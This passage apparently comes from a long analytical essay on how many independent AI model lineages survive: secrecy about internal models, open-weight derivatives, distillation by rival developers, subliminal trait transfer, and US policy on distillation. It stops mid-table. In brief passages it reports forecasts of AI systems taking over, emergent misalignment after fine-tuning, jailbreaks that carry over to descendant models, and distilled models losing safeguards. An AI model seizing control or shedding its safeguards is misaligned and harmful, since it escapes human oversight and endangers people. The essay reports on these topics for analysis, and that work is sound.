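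So far the market has mostly behaved as Hanson expected. GPT-4's large lead lasted about a year, and the leading models' capabilities have since converged. But his argument relies on developers continuing to learn and buy from one another. A company whose agents do most of its research needs fewer outside tools, and its agents don't leave and take what they know to a competitor. The company still needs other companies' chips, which may be its most important remaining dependence.

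Opinion has shifted towards expecting faster progress since METR's report. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for b. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems themselves could take over within 6 to 12 months, but it also lists many sceptics. Such a takeover could leave a single lineage in control even if several companies had been level a month before.

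### Keeping the strongest models internal

When a developer sells access to its best model, its rivals can use that model for their own AI research. Suppose the leader in the b = 2 example released each model as soon as it was ready, and the follower used it for all its own research. Both would have equally good AI researchers and would grow at the same percentage rate, so the leader would still be 1.5 times ahead with one month left. If the leader kept its models to itself and nothing leaked, it would be 7 times ahead.

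In practice, a follower would gain less than this from a release, partly because research agents are expensive to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. A rival would have to pay the market price for work that OpenAI can supply to its own staff at cost.

Secrecy also reduces the leak. Rivals can't question an internal model, copy its behaviour or find out which abilities have become achievable. In the earlier table, cutting the leak from 10 to 2 percent a month raises the leader's final advantage from 2.2 to 4.8. Anthropic evidently takes leaks seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other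 developers.

An internal lead is hard for outsiders to detect. A model that nobody can buy has no market share, so it would not show up in the concentration indices used in merger review. It may not show up in public benchmarks either. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's released models alone fit one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Several companies could sell equally good assistants while one of them was far ahead internally.

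A developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue and user data that a release would bring, and a rival that releases its own model could use the money to catch up. Withholding makes sense if the model's help with research is worth more to the developer than sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

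A developer may also be unable to make full use of a powerful model that it keeps to itself. In August, early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, might have critical cyber capabilities led the company to confine it to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected training work temporarily fell by 59 percent. OpenAI's researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so total use barely changed.

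OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. That would let governments see a private lead before it became decisive. Detailed disclosures would also show rivals which methods work. This might help keep more lineages at the frontier, but it would speed up the race for all of them.

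## Open-weight models and their descendants

Some developers let anyone download the weights of their strongest models. People who want a model with different values can adapt an existing one without paying for a frontier training run. As a result, Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of variants, but many of them descend from the same few models.

### How one model becomes thousands

People make new models from downloaded weights in several ways:

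- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, such as medical questions or stories in a certain style.
- An adapter is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full set of changes has 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter builds its changes from two thin grids of 4,096 by 16, which hold only 131,000.
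- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. It usually works only if the models share an ancestor.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.
- Repackaging converts the files to a format that suits particular software or chips.

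*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the families of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One base model, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants. Of the 18 that came directly from it, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants, but the family reached five generations.

The largest family descends from Qwen, a series of models by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The dataset *hf derivatives monthly* lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 70 percent are adapters, 21 percent full fine-tunes and 7 percent quantized copies. They start from 271 Qwen models, but Alibaba made all of those with data and methods it carried forward, so the family is one lineage.

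### Tracing a model's ancestry

Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, but doing so is optional and nobody verifies what they enter (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*). A publisher who leaves out the parent model, by accident or on purpose, makes a derivative look like a new lineage.

Researchers can identify a model's parent from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a parent and child have much more similar weights than two models trained separately. A method called MoTHer links related models by measuring the distance between their weights. It then uses the shape of each model's weight distribution, particularly how many extreme values it has, to determine which model is the parent.

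Ogawa and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the weights, only the probabilities a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants inherit much of the increase. If one model assigns unusually high probabilities to a set of legal documents, and another does so for the same documents and for a set of recipes, the second probably descends from the first. In 25 small family trees that the researchers built themselves, the method found the right parent 74 percent of the time when tested with the actual training examples, compared with 13 to 17 percent for random guessing. But they assumed that the investigator had every model in the family and knew what tasks the models had been trained on. An investigator checking a company that wanted to hide its model's origins probably wouldn't have all the models or know the tasks.

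### A succession of dominant ancestors

Longpre and colleagues tracked Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They included the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, which accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads, and counted at most one download of each model per user per day. In their main analysis, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

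Longpre and colleagues traced each model's recorded parents back to one with no known parent, so that they could credit downloads to the base model's maker instead of the downloaded model's publisher. If someone downloaded a compressed copy of a fine-tuned Llama, for example, Meta got the credit. They credited a merged model's downloads to the first parent listed. They counted a model with no recorded parent as its own ancestor, so gaps in the records make the ancestry look more varied than it is.

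Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing adapters for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share from 20 percent to more than half, even when downloads of derivatives are credited to the base model's maker.

Concentration started to rise again in 2025. In the year to August, models published by DeepSeek received 9.6 percent of downloads, and those published by Qwen received 4.6 percent. Three repackagers received more than 22 percent, partly for converted copies of the same models. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this could be the start of a new consolidation. The rise was still modest, since DeepSeek's and Qwen's shares together add only about 0.01 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

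Those figures include image, speech and classification models. The ancestry of language models is much more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the new models built on them, excluding copies repackaged for home computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent. The February 2026 shares of these two families alone give an index of 0.49, so that month's derivatives had an effective number of ancestors of at most about 2. Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that month, which may have temporarily raised its share.

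The number of Qwen derivatives has kept growing. Constellation Research quotes an August report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were being added each day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

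The model family with the most derivatives isn't necessarily the most used. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts about 6,000 derivatives for DeepSeek in mid-2025, compared with 113,000 for Qwen. Yet in January 2026 DeepSeek handled 31 percent of open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. This was the largest share, ahead of Xiaomi's 27 percent. Counting derivatives therefore probably understates how many lineages people use.

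Leaders have also lost their positions quickly. European models, mainly from the French developer Mistral, accounted for 58 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4 percent two years later. Meta led next and then lost most of its share to Qwen. Fortune (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a broad model family attracts developers, whose derivatives attract more users. Mistral and Meta presumably benefited from the same cycle but still lost their leads when stronger models appeared. So far, the open-model market does not appear to have locked in to a single leader.

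### Whether descendants have different values

Laufer and colleagues examined how traits change from parent model to child, using the tags that publishers attach to their models, such as licence, language and task. Related models were more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random changes would leave a model more like its parent than its siblings. If each child changed two of its parent's ten traits at random, it would share eight with the parent but only about six with a sibling. Siblings can be more like each other than like their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. On Hugging Face, derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. They also list fewer languages, most often just English,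 and their documentation is about half as long. Some of the resemblance may come from the tools people use, since about 30 percent of derivatives have documentation that mentions automatic generation.

None of these traits is a value, but if values changed in the same way, a thousand fine-tunes could all move away from their parent without becoming very different from one another. This could easily happen if their makers trained on the same few popular datasets.

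Experiments suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's values a great deal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that the early stage, in which a model imitates example answers, largely set its values, and that later training on people's preferences rarely changed them. Two companies that start from the same base model could therefore end up with models that have quite different values if they wrote their own example answers. But many people start from a version that has already been through this stage, so their models inherit its values unless their own data counteract them.

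Further training can change a model's values by accident or on purpose. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. An open-weight Qwen model showed the effect too. In 2025 the search company Perplexity deliberately retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776.

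The number of derivatives is a poor guide to the number of value systems, because most derivatives probably aren't meant to change a model's values. People compress or repackage a model to get the same behaviour from a smaller or more convenient file. Most fine-tunes and adapters seem to be for a skill, a style or a format, and their makers have no particular reason to change how the model weighs honesty against kindness.

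Descendants keep some of their base model's weaknesses even when their stated priorities change. Ogawa and colleagues cite research showing that prompts designed to defeat a base model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. Ten descendants with different values might therefore fail together under the same attack, so they offer less protection than ten separate lineages with the same range of values.

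### Cheaper variants, fewer new base models

Open weights make it much cheaper to build a model with unusual values. For example, a developer that started from the larger Olmo 3 base model would skip about 47 days of training. The resulting model need not be far behind the frontier. 凤凰网 reports that leading open models match the scores of the best closed models two to five months later and cost about a tenth as much for some uses.

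The same low cost gives developers a reason not to train their own base models. Suppose training one costs $300 million and adapting a free one costs $20 million. A large company expects to earn $1 billion with its own model or $800 million with an adapted one. Its profit would be $700 million from training and $780 million from adapting, so it adapts. Without the free model, it would have trained its own and started a new lineage. A small company that expects to earn $200 million either way could never have afforded to train a base model, but it can now make a profit of $180 million from a variant of the free one.

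Some evidence suggests that American developers are choosing to adapt existing models. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Few American developers released original models of that size. But adaptations don't always replace new base models. Many of these were conversions that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD made to show off their hardware. AMD might not have trained a giant model anyway, and Nvidia also released large base models of its own.

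Adapting other people's models can also be a step towards training a new one. Hugging Face (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, based all the model options in its Tinker product on open weights. The company later released Inkling, an original model with 952 billion parameters. Governments also fund new models even though free foreign ones are available. South Korea has chosen five organisations to produce competitive domestic models, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers.

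*Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, warns that American developers could lose the ability to set technical standards and norms if the world adopts Chinese open models. A country that adapts a foreign model can change much of the model's behaviour, but it still depends on the foreign developer for the next generation.

### If the releases stopped

The companies that release strong open-weight models could stop at any time. Alibaba offers Qwen to business customers through its cloud platform, so free releases can help it sell computing power. If these releases started to help competitors more than they helped Alibaba, it might keep the next generation closed.

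People could keep making new variants from the weights they had already downloaded, but those variants would fall further behind closed models. If open models were two to five months behind when the releases stopped, and adaptation alone didn't narrow the gap, they would be 14 to 17 months behind a year later. Their developers could try to catch up by training on closed models' outputs.

Meta is a partial precedent for suppliers ceasing to release open models, since it released few in the year after Llama 4 came out in April 2025. About 10 percent of new derivatives were still based on Llama, but its share of open-model text on OpenRouter fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later. OpenRouter reported only the top ten models each month, so some people were probably still using Llama. Llama's users could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek for free. If every supplier stopped releasing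 open models at once, people would probably keep using the old ones for longer or move to closed models.

Several suppliers could well stop supplying models at the same time. Chinese models were the starting point for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, so a Chinese export rule could cut off most of the supply even though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are separate companies. American law could have a similar effect on users in the United States. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

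If a lineage is discontinued and only its weights are available, other developers could fine-tune the last release, but without the original training data they couldn't repeat the base training with improvements. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data received 79 percent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss consortium published its weights, data and training code, so another group with enough computing power could carry on that lineage if the consortium closed.

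## Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation lets a developer train a student model on a rival's answers without having the rival's weights. Large developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions without objection; the dispute is over companies using a competitor's model as the teacher.

### How distillation works

A developer that wanted its model to write better code could proceed as follows:

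1. Write a large set of prompts, such as 100,000 programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, including its reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.7 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty. After enough adjustments, the student answers problems of that kind much as the teacher does.

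Someone who has the teacher's weights can learn more from each answer, because they can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. For the small Pythia models studied in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), that means 50,304 numbers at each step instead of one token. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly show customers only the text.

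A teacher can also score answers that the student writes itself. Reward-based training then makes high-scoring answers more common, so the student learns the teacher's standards for a good answer even if it never copies a sentence.

Distillation gives the student solutions and habits that the teacher's developer may have found through expensive trial and error. It doesn't give the student the teacher's weights, and the student may improve little in subjects the prompts didn't cover. The student's developer also lacks the data and experience used to build the teacher, so it may need to copy the teacher's next generation too.

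### Cheaper rivals, borrowed lineages

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, thinks Chinese companies can distil American models for 5 to 10 percent of what American companies spend, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. If this is even roughly right, distillation lets companies keep competing when they could not otherwise afford to. But their models are partly descended from the models they copied, so the number of companies can grow without adding independent lineages.

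Distillation could even reduce the number of lineages. In the earlier example of a $400 billion market, four developers each had $25 billion left after running costs, just enough to pay for training. Suppose a fifth company enters with an equally good model that it distilled from one of the four for $2.5 billion. Each company now has $16 billion left, which is plenty for the newcomer but too little to pay for the others' training. If one of the three developers it did not copy closes, four companies remain but only three lineages. The newcomer and the developer it copied together hold half the market, so the effective number of lineages falls from 4 to about 2.7. There would also be room for another company to enter by distillation.

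The example exaggerates the danger if the copy is worse than the original. A student model six months behind will take fewer customers from the frontier developers, although it may still force them to cut prices for older capabilities.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In February 2026, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers of training on outputs from its Claude models in breach of its terms:

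| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

The smaller Olmo 3 Think model was trained on 2.3 million borrowed examples. MiniMax's alleged total of exchanges with Claude is nearly six times that number, and DeepSeek's is about a fifteenth of it. Not all of the exchanges are training examples, since some were requests for Claude to grade something.

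If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens, which is small next to the trillions used to pre-train frontier base models. Copying on this scale could strongly affect a model's post-training but would hardly change its base training. On Anthropic's account, then, the three companies' base models could still be largely independent, even if much of their post-training came from Claude.

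Anthropic also alleges that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that trains this way depends on its rival for each new generation, much as people who adapt open-weight models depend on new releases.

The US government made broader accusations in September in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports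 that the White House had already accused Moonshot of this in July.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly reduces their costs and development time. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took. If they are right, DeepSeek is weaker evidence that an independent developer can catch up cheaply. But the agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and neither shows how good the models would have been without distillation.

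Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek is also inconsistent. It dates the copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both after their first release, but even then either the dates or the list must be wrong.

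DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed covered them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry answered the American government in September. The ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a normal practice, and said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. One documented case is Olmo 3, which learned from two Chinese models, though its developer is a non-profit. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't show whether the named companies broke their suppliers' terms.

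In the October article, Johnson notes another objection, that American developers face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations over their own training data. Those lawsuits could make the complaint less fair without affecting whether the copying happened. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, partly from records that matched senior employees' public profiles. Outsiders have to take those records largely on trust, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

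### Looking for the teacher in the student

Researchers outside these companies can look for traces of a teacher model in another model's behaviour. In one of two tests in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used software to write prompts that might make a model misstate its identity, then counted how often it claimed to be another developer's model. DeepSeek-V3 did this in 25 percent of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. DeepSeek-V3's figure fell to 7 percent when the researchers counted only cases in which the prompt itself contained no words about identity, so some of the apparent leaks may have come from the prompts.

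Their other test compared models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. Another language model scored the similarity from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's May version scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.1 3.63. Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. But two correct solutions to a maths problem will look alike whoever wrote them, so high similarity doesn't by itself show that one model was trained on another's outputs.

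Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, addressed this problem by studying choices that a task leaves open. They gave 18 models customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. To cancel a flight, for instance, every model must use the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking again first. The researchers treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it, and excluded it. For the remaining tools, they counted how often each model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in using or skipping the tool.

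They averaged this score with two others. One covers the order in which a model works, such as whether it checks a change after making it. The other covers how it reuses one tool's results in the next. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Average of the three scores | Optional tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
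| Kimi-K2 (standard) | 77.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was almost as similar to Sonnet 4.5 as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 was. On optional tools alone, it was slightly more similar than Opus 4.1. It also shared Claude's chatty manner, including frequent use of "Perfect!" and "Excellent!"

To check that distillation can produce this kind of resemblance, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out 200 tasks. The Qwen model's average similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek's R1, whose outputs were not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A standard method of comparing sequences of actions showed large increases in similarity to both models, so it could not distinguish the influence of a specific teacher from general improvement.

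This makes distillation a plausible explanation for Kimi's resemblance to Claude, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot targeted Claude's tool use in particular. But the resemblance could also come from similar training exercises, or from both companies rewarding careful checking because customers like it. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi resembled Claude more than it resembled GPT-5, which counts against the idea that all the models had converged on one style but doesn't rule out an influence shared only by Claude and Kimi.

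Some of the details also fit inheritance less well. The standard Kimi-K2 scored 70.2 percent on optional tools, below GPT-5, although it comes from the same developer as the other Kimi model. Doubao scored 68.5 percent when it reasoned at length and 76.9 percent at a medium setting, so changing one model's setting can shift its score by more than the gap between some developers. When Kimi and Claude both failed a task, they agreed on 36 percent of optional choices, compared with 39 percent when Kimi and GPT-5 both failed. If Kimi had inherited Claude's blind spots, one would expect its failures to resemble Claude's more than GPT-5's.

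### Traits hidden in numbers

Even a strong resemblance in tool use would reveal little about values, since looking up a customer by email instead of by name has little to do with morality. Researchers studying *subliminal learning* test whether a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, and produced answers such as "Purrfect!"

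A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's liking for cats equals w₁ and the number it writes equals w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's developer raises w₁ to 1, which also changes the number the teacher writes from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns to write 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student ends up with half the teacher's liking for cats. In a model from a different lineage, the liking for cats might depend on a third weight that has no effect on the numbers. Learning to write 1 would then not change that model's liking for cats.

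Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this for teachers and students with the same starting weights, and found that the effect largely disappeared between different base models. Later work found that the effect can cross between lineages, but is usually much weaker when it does. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

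Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted transfer as clear when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
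| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared ancestry mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 pairs, the outside teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. Since anyone can read these probabilities from an open-weight model, open-weight teachers may pass on more hidden traits to other lineages than closed ones.

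Ordinary language also seems to carry traits between lineages better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two 2026 experiments that suggest this, one of which found that traits transferred across model families through natural-language text. Commercial distillation uses language and code, so the experiments with numbers may understate how much passes between companies' models.

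Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) relates the effect to steering, a technique that pushes a model towards a trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Traits that steering could not produce, such as a love of raccoons, did not pass to students either. The parts of the pattern that affect unrelated text seem to be specific to each model, which would explain the weaker transfer between lineages. Tang and colleagues found the same link with steering, but it disappeared when they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. They also produced the effect by retraining all of a model's weights, so it can't depend entirely on adapters (the LoRA in the earlier paper's title).

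Checking a student for one known trait may miss others it picked up from its teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also became fonder of animals, cities or colours similar to the teacher's favourite, and their preference for these often grew more than their preference for the favourite itself. The teachers and students shared the same base model, so the experiments don't establish that this happens between different companies' models.

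The traits in most of these experiments are trivial, and Tang and colleagues worked mainly with small models. The researchers also deliberately gave their teacher models strong preferences. It is still unknown whether a priority such as honesty over obedience would pass between two large, separately built models.

### Values in plain sight and missing safeguards

Values can also pass to a student openly, through the content of the teacher's answers. A student trained on a teacher's replies to personal dilemmas will learn which considerations the teacher puts first. The study of Llama and Qwen models mentioned earlier found that imitating example answers largely sets a model's values, and distillation often supplies such examples.

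But the student's developer chooses the prompts. The capabilities that Anthropic lists as targets are mostly coding, reasoning and tool use, where moral priorities seldom come up. A developer can even use a teacher to instil values that the teacher's maker would reject. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, Claude would have improved a rival's skills while helping to make the rival's values less like Claude's.

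Safeguards are especially easy to lose. If a developer copies 200,000 coding answers and none of them is a refusal, the student has no refusals to learn from. If the data does include some, the developer can delete them. A company may also block dangerous requests with filters that are separate from the model, and a student trained on the model's answers doesn't inherit those filters.

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, warns that they may keep a frontier model's capabilities but lose its guardrails. Neither reports a test comparing distilled models with their teachers, and the developer of a distilled model can add new safeguards. A distilled model that loses its teacher's safeguards technically adds to the number of value systems, since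 it will do things its teacher would refuse, but this is hardly the diversity that people want as a hedge against mistaken values.

### AI-written text on the web

A developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to. People publish chatbots' answers in articles, code and forum posts, and developers collect these pages as training data. If 5 percent of a 10-trillion-token data set came from AI models, that share would be 500 billion tokens, about 16 times the 32 billion estimated above for all the exchanges Anthropic reported.

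The most popular chatbots probably write most of this text, so a developer that never prompts a competitor's model could still train on outputs from whichever lineage had the most users when the developer collected its data. An early leader might influence later models long after its customers had left.

Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this route. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for the post-trained version. Yet the post-trained version was the least similar to GPT-4o of all the models they compared. Lee and colleagues took the higher rates in base models as a sign that more distillation happens in early training. A simpler explanation is that developers have not yet trained a base model to give its own name, so it outputs one that often appears in its data.

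If training on AI-written text from the web counted as descent, nearly every model trained on recent web data would belong to one lineage. Rules for customers' accounts can't prevent this kind of training, and filtering out the text would require reliable ways of recognising it.

### Whether a ban would create independent lineages

The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, 2026), aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed American models. It would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would also authorise adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations.

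Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031. It was still not law on November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

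The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. A developer could partly decide what the law covers by rewriting its terms. In October, Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to develop voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of methods and data among open models.

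Supporters of these measures give different reasons for why Chinese companies distil. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that distillation lets China get around American limits on chip exports instead of training its own models. If a shortage of chips is the reason, a ban on distillation won't get these companies more chips, and those that can't train a frontier model independently may fall behind or close. Harrigan believes that Chinese companies are deliberately saving their money while American ones pay for the research, and could invest heavily later. If he is right, a ban would give them a reason to invest sooner, which might produce more independent lineages.

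Each explanation may be true of some companies. Alibaba has a large cloud business that could pay for more of its own research, whereas a start-up such as StepFun has fewer resources. These companies seem to rely on distillation far more in post-training than in pre-training, so many could probably continue without it, but with weaker models or slower releases. It is hard to predict how many customers would wait for them.

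A ban could also protect the lineages that others copy. In the $400 billion example, keeping out the distilled model would have left all four original developers able to pay for their training. But H.R. 8283 targets foreign companies, so it would do little to stop American developers from training on one another's outputs, and it would not stop them from building on Chinese open-weight models, which may already carry traits from Claude or GPT. China has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against its companies over distillation. If these included limits on releasing open weights, developers elsewhere would lose some of the models they now adapt.

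## What keeps several lineages in the market

Most of the forces described so far favour whoever is ahead, yet several frontier lineages are still competing. People who argue about whether this will last often compare AI developers to species under natural selection, and the comparison can support either side.

### Competitive exclusion

According to the ecological principle of *competitive exclusion*, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource can't share a habitat indefinitely, because the one that uses the resource slightly better will replace the other. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one died out. When he grew the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

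A simple equation describes the replacement. If p is one variant's share of a population, its share grows at the rate

s × p × (1 − p)

where s is its advantage, meaning the difference between its growth rate and its rival's. Growth is slow while the variant is rare, because there are few copies to multiply, and slow again when it is nearly universal, because there are few rivals left to replace.

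If the variant's advantage is 10 percent a month, the ratio of its share to its rival's grows at that rate, compounded continuously. For the variant to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 92 months. With an advantage of 1 percent a month, the same rise would take about 77 years, by which time the competition would probably have changed completely.

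The result can be different if the advantage shrinks as the variant spreads. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. Let s be 0.10 − 0.15p:

| Variant's share, p | Monthly advantage, s |
|---|---|
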